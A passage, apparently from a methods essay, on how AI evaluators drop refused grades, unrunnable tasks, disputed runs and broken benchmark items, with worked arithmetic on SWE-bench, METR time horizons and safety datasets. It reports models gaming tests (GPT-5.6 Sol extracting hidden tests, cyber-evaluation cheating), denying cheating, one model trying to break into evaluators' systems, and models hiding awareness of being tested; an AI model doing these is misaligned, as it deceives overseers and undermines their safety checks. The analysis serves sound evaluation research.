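People can grade what the models refuse to grade, but it takes time. Jain and colleagues estimate that labelling five models' comments took 200 person-hours, or a little over two minutes per comment. At that pace, the 408 African-language judgments that Claude Fable 5 failed to give would take about 16 hours. The work would also need speakers of ten languages, who would spend those hours reading harmful requests. Azime and colleagues had a model write their prompts partly to limit how much of this material people had to see.

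A small random sample of the refused cases reduces cost and exposure, and still gives an unbiased estimate if the human grades are accurate. Checking only the apparent failures gives a biased estimate, because it can lower the failure rate but never raise it. Menezes and colleagues read the six responses, out of 218, in which their program had found no refusal phrase. Four were refusals in unexpected words and only one was harmful, so the failure rate fell from 2.8% to 0.46%. That correction was worthwhile, but they did not report a similar check of the other 212 responses.

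### A "cannot judge" option

Evaluators can also give the grader an explicit option to give no score. Without one, many models will give a score even when they lack the necessary information. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested models that grade answers to questions about images on a scale from 1 to 10. In one test they deleted the question and replaced the image with a black one, leaving only the answer. GPT-5.1's scores fell by an average of just 20% of the possible drop, equivalent to a 9 becoming a 7.4, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 99% of it.

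Lee and colleagues treat a large drop as the correct response, but a low score can be misleading too, because the answer may have been perfect for the original question and the grader can't check this. A "cannot judge" label would separate bad answers from those the grader can't assess. Some graders in Bellibatlu and colleagues' tests returned "UNCLEAR" even though the instructions did not offer that option.

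Giving the grader a "cannot judge" option doesn't supply the missing score. A grader might use it for any difficult case, which could remove more hard cases than before. Other graders might rarely use it, since a model that gives a high score without seeing the question may not choose the option when it should. The option makes no difference if the provider blocks the request before it reaches the grader.

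## Leaving out whole tasks and disputed runs

When a grader refuses to score a response, the evaluator loses one result. Evaluators also leave out whole tasks that won't run on their computers, and they discard runs in which they think the model cheated or recognised the test. These choices matter most in tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or automating AI research, because developers use those tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. If evaluators drop tasks that the model would have failed, it looks more capable, which at least leads to caution. The dangerous error is to drop tasks that it would have solved, because the score is then too low and hides an ability.

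### The 23 problems missing from GPT-5's score

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems from Python projects. A model gets the code and a description of the problem, and its fix counts as correct if the project's tests pass. The benchmark tests general coding skill, which is a large part of what evaluators look for when they ask whether a model could automate AI research.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 solved 74.9% of these problems, but used only 477 of them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists the other 23 and gives two slightly different reasons for omitting them. Under a chart, OpenAI wrote that their solutions "did not reliably pass on our infrastructure", and in a footnote that they "could not run" there. A problem that never runs produces no result that could influence the decision to omit it, but if it passes on some attempts, someone has to decide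 how much unreliability is too much. "Solutions" probably means the correct fixes that come with the benchmark, in which case OpenAI could have chosen the 23 without looking at GPT-5's answers.

GPT-5's score of 74.9% on 477 problems is equivalent to solving 357.3 of them (presumably an average over several runs). Its score on the full set of 500 would be 71.5% (357.3/500) if it failed all 23 missing problems, and 76.1% (380.3/500) if it solved them all.

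Anthropic had reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 in the same week, which falls inside that range. GPT-5 needed to solve about 15 of the 23 to match that score. At its usual rate it would have solved 17, so it probably kept its lead, but a lead of 0.4 points is only two problems in 500.

The comparison with OpenAI's older model o3 is much more reliable. OpenAI left out the same 23 problems for every model in its table, and o3 scored 69.1%. Even if o3 had solved all 23 and GPT-5 none, GPT-5 would still lead by almost one point.

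### Other subsets of the same test

Omissions like this were common. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how that research group runs the test, gives the number of problems that several evaluators used:

| Evaluator and model | Problems used | Problems omitted | Width of the worst-case range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 477 | 23 | 4.6 points |
| Epoch AI, all models | 484 | 16 | 3.2 points |
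| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | 11 | 2.2 points |
| Anthropic, later models | 500 | 0 | None |

Some of Epoch AI's 16 problems have tests that need network access, and others need incompatible software versions. Epoch AI blocks network access to prevent cheating, which may have made some valid problems impossible to run.

Epoch AI also checked whether its omissions were unusual. At least one model had solved 11 of the 16 in runs by the benchmark's developers. In those runs, GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% on all 500 problems and would have scored 59.8% without the 16. That means it solved about ten of them, close to its normal success rate. This is good evidence that the omission hardly affected GPT-5 Mini, though it tells us less about stronger models or about OpenAI's 23. The five problems that no model solved could be hard or broken. (OpenAI later audited the benchmark for faulty problems.)

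The evaluators disclosed all of these removals by giving the number of problems they used, and anyone can use OpenAI's list to run the missing ones. Anthropic went back to using all 500 problems, which suggests that many of the removed problems can be repaired.

### Gaps in tests of dangerous capabilities

Leaving out tasks can matter more when a safety decision depends on the score. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that solves more than 60% of 40 hacking tasks. Five tasks won't run, and the model solves 20 of the other 35, or 57%. Its score on all 40 could have been anywhere from 50% to 62.5%, so it might have crossed the threshold. The missing tasks may also be unusually informative, since a realistic attack on several connected machines is harder to set up than a puzzle in a single file.

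Evaluators sometimes suspend a whole group of tests. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. It then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and by 1 October it could resume most evaluation activity, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause was the right response, but it affected the tests most likely to reveal a serious danger, and an average over the remaining tests would not show that these were missing.

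### How a time horizon works

Many discussions of AI progress use a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for two hours. When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure with other METR researchers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes.

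METR runs each model several times on each of about 230 tasks, then fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's horizon, the model's chance of success is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. β controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting program finds the *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

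METR's test suite has few very long tasks, so removing a handful can change a model's measured time horizon a lot. METR tested this by leaving out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, a sensible precaution because a model may have seen them in training. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the scores looked legitimate. If they were, leaving out the public tasks would have hidden real ability in AI research, the field that worries evaluators most.

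Deleting failures on easy tasks as flukes can also lower a model's time horizon, making the model look less capable. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from 12 hours to nine. The occasional failures on those tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, so it reached a 50% success rate only at long task lengths. Without them, the curve was steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

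According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR also changed its set of tasks in 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, and its estimate of the speed of AI progress went up. Because METR made both changes together, the higher estimate doesn't show the effect of the removals alone.

### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case of a result that depends on how evaluators treat disputed runs. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

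To find such runs, METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide on the scores. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but this time it published the results of three different rules:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
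| Remove the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest estimate is about a day and a half of human work, and the highest is nearly seven weeks. The interval around the middle estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. Its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two higher estimates depend on extending a curve far beyond the useful data.

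An invented example shows why removing the disputed runs isn't a neutral compromise. A model attempts a two-hour task ten times and solves it honestly eight times. It also attempts a 32-hour task ten times, succeeding honestly once, failing honestly four times and cheating five times. With only two task lengths, the curve passes exactly through both success rates.

| Treatment of the five cheating runs | Success rate on the 32-hour task | 50% time horizon |
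|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 1 of 10 | 5.8 hours |
| Remove | 1 of 5 | 8 hours |
| Count as success | 6 of 10 | 101 hours |

Removing the runs means assuming that, without cheating, the model would have succeeded in them as often as in its honest attempts. But a model may be more likely to cheat when it is stuck. The honest runs would then include too large a share of successes, and the estimated horizon would be too long. If the model had cheated in all ten attempts at the long task, removing them would leave only the two-hour task, and many different curves would fit. Something similar happened to METR, which had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.

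The case for METR's standard rule is strong, because a model that copies the answer has not shown that it can do the work, and counting the copy as a success would reward cheating. But the model might still have been able to do the work without copying. For a safety decision, 11.3 hours is therefore better treated as a lower bound on what the model could do honestly. A developer who used it as the best estimate could underestimate a dangerous ability. Some cheating is also evidence of skill, since finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment is close to what a hacking test measures.

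METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion seems reasonable, but the test meant to provide independent evidence contributed little to it. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not alter its conclusions.

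Longer tasks should help. METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. METR added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none useful. A task that people grade by hand has no hidden test suite for a model to extract, so it should produce fewer disputed runs, though the grading takes longer.

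The problem may also shrink if models cheat less, because METR's three rules would give more similar results with fewer disputed runs. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But METR warned in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that a fall in visible misbehaviour could mean that models had learned to avoid detection. Undetected cheating counts as success under all three rules.

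### Cheating on a task with no solution

The UK AI Security Institute also found cheating in its cyber evaluations, which ask a model to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried to get round the rules, and that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* calls such rates lower bounds, because the language model used to detect cheating can miss it.

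For every capability evaluation it publishes, the institute reviews the records by hand to make sure cheating has not inflated the score. The review doesn't show how capable a model would have been without cheating, and the post doesn't specify whether a run with successful cheating would count as a failure or be left out of the total.

Asking the model whether it cheated is not a reliable alternative. Models did not consistently admit to cheating when the institute asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often left it out of their written reasoning.

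A configuration error made one task in the institute's tests impossible to solve, so a capability score should leave it out. But while attempting the task, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert, though it caused no damage. An evaluator who had deleted the task and its records without reading them would have lost one of the most alarming results in the set.

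### Failed human attempts

Time horizons also leave out some human results. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Suppose one expert finishes in four hours, another in nine, and a third gives up after 20. METR's method records a length of six hours (the square root of 4 × 9), and the third expert's 20 hours don't count. If failed attempts mean a task is harder than its recorded length suggests, a model that solves it gets too little credit.

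ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A ten-hour horizon would become roughly 13 to 15 hours. The estimated doubling time, which measures the speed of progress, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Leaving out the failures could still matter for a safety threshold set at a fixed number of hours, because it makes every model look less capable.

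METR gives human failures little weight because, as *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* explains, participants had weak incentives to finish the long tasks. Someone might quit because the pay isn't worth another day's work, even if the task isn't especially difficult. The post argues for using the failures anyway, on the grounds that imperfect human data is a better comparison than a fixed success rate that no human had to meet.

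Other errors push the estimates in the opposite direction. METR's participants knew less about each task than a professional would know about their own work, so they probably took longer. The longest recorded times are also likely to be overestimates, because the highest values in noisy data usually are. By one of METR's estimates, correcting for that noise would shorten the leading models' horizons by about 30%, although the right correction could be anything from zero to 60%. The 28% to 47% increase reflects only one correction, so the true horizons could be longer or shorter than the published ones.

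When no human participant finishes a task, METR estimates its length and keeps it in the test. These estimates are rough, with about 80% falling within a factor of four of the true length. But dropping these tasks would be worse, because it would remove many of the hardest ones and leave even less data about the most capable models.

A correction of a given percentage also means more at some time horizons than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although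 both are tenfold increases.

### Runs in which the model suspects a test

Some models write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that this happened in 1% to 2% of cases with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in 20.6% with later experimental models. Models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed this awareness and less when they added it.

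If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its good behaviour in those runs is poor evidence of how it treats real users, which is the main argument for excluding them. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, adds that a model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. In both cases, keeping the runs would make the model look safer than it is.

Suppose a model suspects a test in 600 of 1,000 runs and behaves unsafely in six of them. In the other 400, it behaves unsafely in 20. The overall unsafe rate is 2.6%, but excluding the runs where the model suspected a test would raise it to 5% and make the published result less favourable.

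Excluding runs in which a model suspects a test could have the opposite effect if suspicion depends on the scenario. A model may become suspicious when a scenario is unusually dramatic, for example when it happens to find an unguarded password and a reason to steal it. These scenarios may also give it the strongest reason to misbehave, so removing them would leave milder ones in which even an unsafe model might behave well. Exclusion would also select runs by an outcome, the model's suspicion, which can distort comparisons between models.

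A filter can remove runs in which the model suspects it is being tested only if that suspicion is detectable. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes signs that Anthropic's Claude Mythos recognised tests without mentioning them in its reasoning. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at hiding such awareness. The remaining runs may therefore include those in which the model hid its suspicion best.

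If a model considered that it might be in a test in 950 of 1,000 runs, excluding those runs would leave only 50. Even if those 50 were a random sample and none were unsafe, the true rate of unsafe runs could be as high as 7.1%. With no assumptions about the excluded runs, the rate across all 1,000 could be anywhere from zero to 95%. The filter would also be too broad, because a model can consider that it might be in a test, decide that it probably isn't, and carry on as normal.

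Evaluators can instead publish how often the model suspected it was being tested beside the score, so that readers at least know how much of the evidence is open to doubt. They can go further with the experiments Hobbhahn describes, in which researchers change the model's awareness of being tested and compare its behaviour. This lets evaluators keep every scenario, including those that nearly always make the model suspicious.

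## Telling a hard case from a broken one

Some of the tasks evaluators leave out are broken, and keeping them isn't always the cautious choice. In a test of dangerous abilities, an impossible task makes a model look less capable than it is.

### How broken items hide differences between models

Broken items do more damage as models improve. A better model fails fewer of the valid items but still fails the broken ones, so they make up a larger share of its failures. Suppose 25 of a test's 500 items are broken in a way that makes every model fail them. A model that gets every valid item right would still score only 95%, and all of its failures would be on broken items.

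| | Model that scores 90% | Model that scores 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 25 |
| Failures on broken items | 25 | 25 |
| Broken share of failures | Half | All |
| Score on the 475 valid items | 94.7% | 100% |

If 5% of a test's items are broken, a model that answers every valid item correctly still appears to fail one item in twenty, and no later model will score above 95%. Broken items also make the relative gaps between models look smaller. Suppose 25 of a test's 500 items are broken, and one model fails ten of the valid items while another fails five. The first fails valid items twice as often, but the published failure rates are 7% and 6%.

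Rare failures are the hardest to measure. In a note on the limits of its time horizons, METR points out that measuring 99% reliability would require label noise (the share of items with a wrong answer key or similar fault) to be far below 1%. If a test had enough broken tasks to cap every model's success rate at 98%, METR would estimate every model's 99% time horizon as zero. Safety evaluators often look for failures much rarer than 1%. If 1% of items are broken and always count as failures, a model that fails one valid item in 1,000 gets a published failure rate of 1.1%, while one that fails ten times as many valid items gets 2.0%.

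Faulty questions have badly distorted at least one model's ranking. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) reports that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, were invalid. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on the original questions and second after researchers revised them. Some of the faults were in the grading program, which on one question accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

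### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the best evidence that a model's remaining failures can be mostly due to flaws in the test. SWE-bench Verified is the coding benchmark from which OpenAI left out 23 problems when it tested GPT-5. The benchmark had already been cleaned in 2024, when OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and used the results to select 500.

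In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out why, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every fault they flagged. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over details. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In 26, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't require. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a code change that had fixed three. The other seven had other kinds of faults.

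These 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would score 83.6%. Most of the apparent room for improvement above 80.9% was therefore not real.

The audit gives much weaker support for deleting every problem that models fail, because the engineers found no serious fault in 56 of the 138. A model that solved the other 362 problems and none of the 138 would score 72.4%. Removing the 82 faulty problems would raise its score to 86.6%, but removing all 138 would raise it to 100% and hide 56 genuine failures.

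OpenAI also didn't audit the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently. Tests can be too lenient as well as too strict, and an audit of failures misses the wrong answers that lenient tests accept. Suppose 40 of 500 problems reject every answer, another 40 accept every answer, and a model solves 60% of the 420 sound ones.

| Treatment | Score |
|---|---|
| Keep all 500 problems | 58.4% |
| Audit the failures and remove the 40 that are too strict | 63.5% |
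| Audit everything and remove all 80 | 60.0% |

In this example, auditing only the failures makes the score less accurate than leaving the faults in.

Models sometimes pass broken items. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter, so its training data probably contained the answer or notes about it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly for this reason.

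### Automatic label cleaning

Few teams can pay six engineers to read every suspicious item, so researchers have looked for ways to find wrong labels automatically. One well-known method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) developed for datasets that sort items into classes, such as "harmful" and "harmless". It works in three steps:

1. Researchers train a classifier on part of the dataset and have it predict the labels of the rest. They rotate the parts until every item has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
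2. They set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the classifier gave to that class on items with that label.
3. For each item, they take the most probable class among those that reach their thresholds. If it differs from the item's label, they flag the item.

If *X*ⱼ is the set of items labelled *j*, the threshold for class *j* is

$$t_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\hat{p}(j\mid x)$$

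Suppose the threshold is 90% for "harmful" and 70% for "harmless". The method would flag a prompt labelled "harmful" if the classifier gave it a 75% chance of being harmless. It would not flag a prompt labelled "harmless" that had a 75% chance of being harmful, because the classifier usually gives harmful prompts a higher probability of being harmful than that.

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labelling error depends on an item's true class, not on the item itself. Under this assumption, people are no more likely to mislabel a subtle harmful prompt than a blatant one. But the classifier that the method uses to find errors makes more mistakes on subtle prompts. If it gave a jailbreak disguised as a bedtime story an 80% chance of being harmless, the method would flag the correct label as an error. An evaluator who deleted flagged items without reading them would remove the jailbreak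 from the dataset.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten popular sets of images, text and audio. Five online workers then checked each flagged item, or a random sample of them for the two largest sets. The paper estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, which supports the case for cleaning. But only 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. In the image set CIFAR-10, only 54 of 275 were, so automatic deletion would have removed about four valid images for every wrong label. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors people recognise in CIFAR-10 don't match the ones confident learning finds.

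Some of the correctly labelled images that the method flagged were hard cases, such as an aeroplane seen from the pilot's seat. The corrections made less difference than those to GSM8K. Northcutt and colleagues found that fixing or removing the wrong labels in CIFAR-10 and the larger image set ImageNet did not change the ranking of the models.

### Comparing the answers of many models

Newer methods look at which models pass an item. If models that do well overall tend to fail it while weaker ones pass, the answer key may be wrong. Truong and colleagues used patterns like this to pick the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks, and human reviewers found faults in up to 84% of them. An expert guided by the method also found 16 faulty GSM8K questions that a cleaned version published earlier by others had missed.

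Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, give each item a ceiling. They model the probability that a model's answer matches the answer key as

$$P=c+(d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$$

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and *c* is roughly the chance of matching by a guess. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases. The ceiling *d* is the probability that an extremely strong model would match the key. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each item twice, once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0, and flag the item if zero fits better. In that case, stronger models are moving away from the official answer.

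They applied this to 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, and flagged 874 items. Of these, 81% had a wrong label or no single right answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. That is impressive for a method that doesn't use the items' text. But the analysis included about 18,300 unflagged items, so the method missed roughly 550 faulty items and caught about 710. The other 165 or so flagged items had correct labels.

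These figures also depend on GPT-5.4, which combined the judgements of several strong models to decide which labels were wrong. If strong models share a mistake, the method could flag a correct label as wrong, and GPT-5.4 could then agree.

### What the results cannot show

Land and Bikel acknowledge that a low ceiling can mean a wrong label, a question with no clear answer, or one that is too hard for the best models. Suppose the answer key for two questions is A, and the 20 strongest models answer B to both. The key is wrong for the first question but right for the second, which misleads all 20 models. If the weaker models' answers also match across the two questions, any rule based only on the results must keep both or delete both, so someone has to read the questions to tell them apart.

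The problem is worse in safety tests, because being more capable can make a model fail. To answer an encoded harmful request, a model must first decode it. Weaker models may pass because they can't read the request, while stronger models fail, and this pattern looks like a wrong label. Truong and colleagues assume that a single ability explains a benchmark's results, and they note that a valid item can look suspicious when the benchmark measures several.

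AIR-Bench, the safety benchmark among their nine, contains a disputable example. One prompt, written in heavy slang, asks for a graphic novel character, a South Asian "bird" and tech entrepreneur who tricks and schemes her way up the corporate ladder. It is meant to test whether a model will write a negative stereotype. Models that took "bird" literally wrote about birds and scored better. Truong and colleagues list the prompt as invalid because it is ambiguous.

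But the prompt could also be a hard case. Real users write in slang, and a model that understood the request and wrote the stereotype failed in the way the test was designed to catch. The clearer fault is in the scoring, which gave models credit for misreading the prompt. An evaluator could mark those responses as misunderstandings and keep the prompt.

Comparing models also reveals nothing about an item they all agree on. Land and Bikel set aside 1,685 items where every model that writes answers gave the same answer. Many came from safety sets, and in most cases the shared answer matched the key.

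Broken items can still be useful after an evaluator removes them from the score. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, which rates other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they detected, while similar models agreed with 38%. That model's developers may have accidentally trained it on some of the test data or tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. As with GPT-5.2, unexpected success on broken items was a warning about the model's other scores.

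### When annotators disagree

Human readers don't always agree on whether a case is hard or broken. *WildGuard* tested moderation tools on 1,725 pairs of prompts and responses. Three people labelled each pair, with "unsure" as an option, and *WildGuard* removed items on which no two agreed. The paper doesn't give the number removed, but its breakdown by topic adds up to 1,699 prompts, which suggests a loss of 26, or 1.5%. That loss is small, but so was WildGuard's lead over GPT-4 at recognising harmful prompts (an F1 score of 88.9% against 87.9%).

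The team then rechecked the labels that GPT-4 disagreed with. This was a sensible way to save time, but changing a yes-or-no label after such a check always makes it match GPT-4's answer, and any mistakes that GPT-4 shared with the annotators stay in the test.

With only three annotators, it is hard to tell a careless label from a minority view. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They excluded 19 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

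Rater counts from before and after show that this filter removed 14 of the 61 men but 5 of the 62 women. It removed 6 of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latine raters. With numbers this small, some of the difference could be chance, and the reasons for exclusion seem fair. But a quality check that doesn't use gender or ethnicity can still change whose opinions are counted. The released dataset includes all 123 raters, with 350 rows each (43,050 in total), so other researchers can put the excluded ratings back.

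Agreement also varied between groups, so a rule for dropping disputed conversations could remove different ones depending on who the raters were. By two measures, White raters agreed with one another more than other groups did and multiracial raters agreed less; by a third, Latine raters agreed most. These measures don't show which groups found more conversations unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues write that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from mistakes, badly designed tasks and poor items.

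Experts and ordinary raters disagreed even more. In 30% of the conversations, a safety expert chose "unsafe" and most of the other raters chose "safe". The reverse happened in 4%. If the expert labelled half of all the conversations unsafe, the majority would have labelled 24% unsafe. Dropping the conversations they disagreed on would then leave an unsafe rate of 30%. The cleaning would hide many of the failures the expert identified, but it would still overstate the failure rate by the majority's standard.

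### Disputed labels in C-SafeQA

Yang and colleagues handle disagreement more openly in C-SafeQA, their Chinese safety benchmark. They label a response "disputed" if they can't settle whether it is safe, leave it out of the unsafe rate, and keep it in the public dataset. Only 465 of the 37,660 responses are disputed, but all of them are answers to adversarial prompts, and 365 come from two attacks that use codes. One encodes the request and asks the model to decode it, and the other asks for the answer in code.

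| Responses | Unsafe | Safe | Disputed | Unsafe rate without disputed | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,079 | 30,116 | 465 | 19.0% | 18.8% to 20.0% |
| Encoded request | 319 | 607 | 150 | 34.4% | 29.6% to 43.6% |
| Encoded answer | 187 | 1,750 | 215 | 9.7% | 8.7% to 18.7% |

The disputed labels barely affect the overall rate, but the true rate for encoded answers could be almost twice the published one. This uncertainty may arise because encoded answers are hard to grade, so it doesn't show that they are more dangerous. The labels are public, so readers who care about attacks that use codes can calculate these bounds or decode the disputed answers.

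### Safeguards for hard cases

In a blind review, reviewers don't know whether the target model failed an item, so they can't look harder for faults in its failures. They need a mixture of passed and failed items, because they would soon work out the result if every item were a failure. They also have to read the model's responses to find grading faults like the one with "$7.00", so the evaluator should hide the grade and the model's name at that stage.

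Even a blind reviewer may call a problem broken because it is too difficult for them. Evaluators can guard against this by requiring reviewers to name a specific fault that doesn't depend on any model's result. For example, a reviewer could call a problem broken because its tests require a function name that the description doesn't give, but not because no model has ever solved it.

OpenAI's audit was one-sided, which auditing passed items at the same rate as failed ones corrects, though a full review can take a lot of work. With six engineers per problem, the 138 failures took at least 828 reviews, and the other 362 problems would have taken 2,172 more. A random sample of 60 of those would have taken only 360. If the engineers had found no faults in that sample, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of faulty problems among the 362 would have been about 5%, or 18 problems.

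Audit rates can differ between groups of items as long as the evaluator knows the rates and selects items at random within each group. Yang and colleagues had three models label each response, then had human experts inspect 20% of the responses on which all three agreed, 40% of those with a two-to-one split and 80% of those with three different labels. The experts labelled the responses independently before comparing answers. To estimate the overall error rate, an evaluator can adjust for the different rates, for example by counting each inspected response from the 20% group five times. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this review can still miss mistakes that all the models share, since experts inspect the smallest share of responses where the models agree.

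Repairing an item is usually better than deleting it, because the test keeps any real difficulty the item had. Of the 2,916 wrong labels that workers confirmed in ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues could correct 1,428 because most of the workers agreed on another label. They left the rest out only when calculating corrected scores. Grading faults are often easier to repair. Truong and colleagues found that about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions they checked were invalid, and 93% of those had grading faults. A program that treats "$7" and "$7.00" as the same answer can rescore the old responses without dropping a question or rerunning a model.

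Other repairs change what an item tests. Adding the name `get_annotation` to the problem description would let correct solutions pass, but would also hint at how to write one. Rewriting the slang prompt in standard English would prevent the misunderstanding about birds, but the item would no longer test how models handle slang. After repairs like these, evaluators have to rerun earlier models before comparing their scores with those of new models.

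## What to report, and how to check what was removed

Clinical trials also lose cases when patients drop out. If the sickest leave first, a drug can look better than it is. Researchers can't prevent all these losses, but since 1996 they have had a shared standard for reporting them, CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials). *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the latest version, with 30 items and a diagram of how participants moved through the trial.

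### How trials count their participants

The CONSORT (2025) template has spaces for how many people the researchers assessed, how many they excluded, how many they randomly assigned to each treatment, how many received it, how many dropped out and how many were in the final analysis. Researchers also have to give reasons for the losses. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, this is partly because people who leave the analysis after assignment are unlikely to be typical of everyone in the study. The 2025 version added items on who is included in each analysis and how the researchers handled missing data.

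The CONSORT standard seems to improve reporting. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 items. More careful journals may be more likely to endorse it, so this doesn't prove that CONSORT caused the difference.

Many researchers still leave gaps in what they report. *A review of reporting of participant recruitment and retention in RCTs* checked 133 trial reports from six major journals against an earlier version of the diagram. It found a complete diagram in 48% of them, a partial one in 31% and none in 21%. Every report gave the number of people randomised, but only just over half gave the number excluded before that point. AI evaluators may also omit the number of exclusions, since *Chain of Risk* gave the number of prompts it ran but not the number it had filtered out.

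### A flow table for an evaluation

The following hypothetical evaluation illustrates a similar record. The evaluators collect 5,000 harmful prompts, filter them, run the rest on one model and grade the responses.

| Step | Cases in | Cases lost | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove non-English prompts | 5,000 | 600 | 4,400 |
| Remove duplicates | 4,400 | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Remove very long prompts | 3,000 | 200 | 2,800 |
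| Run the model (crashes) | 2,800 | 90 | 2,710 |
| Read the responses (unreadable) | 2,710 | 110 | 2,600 |
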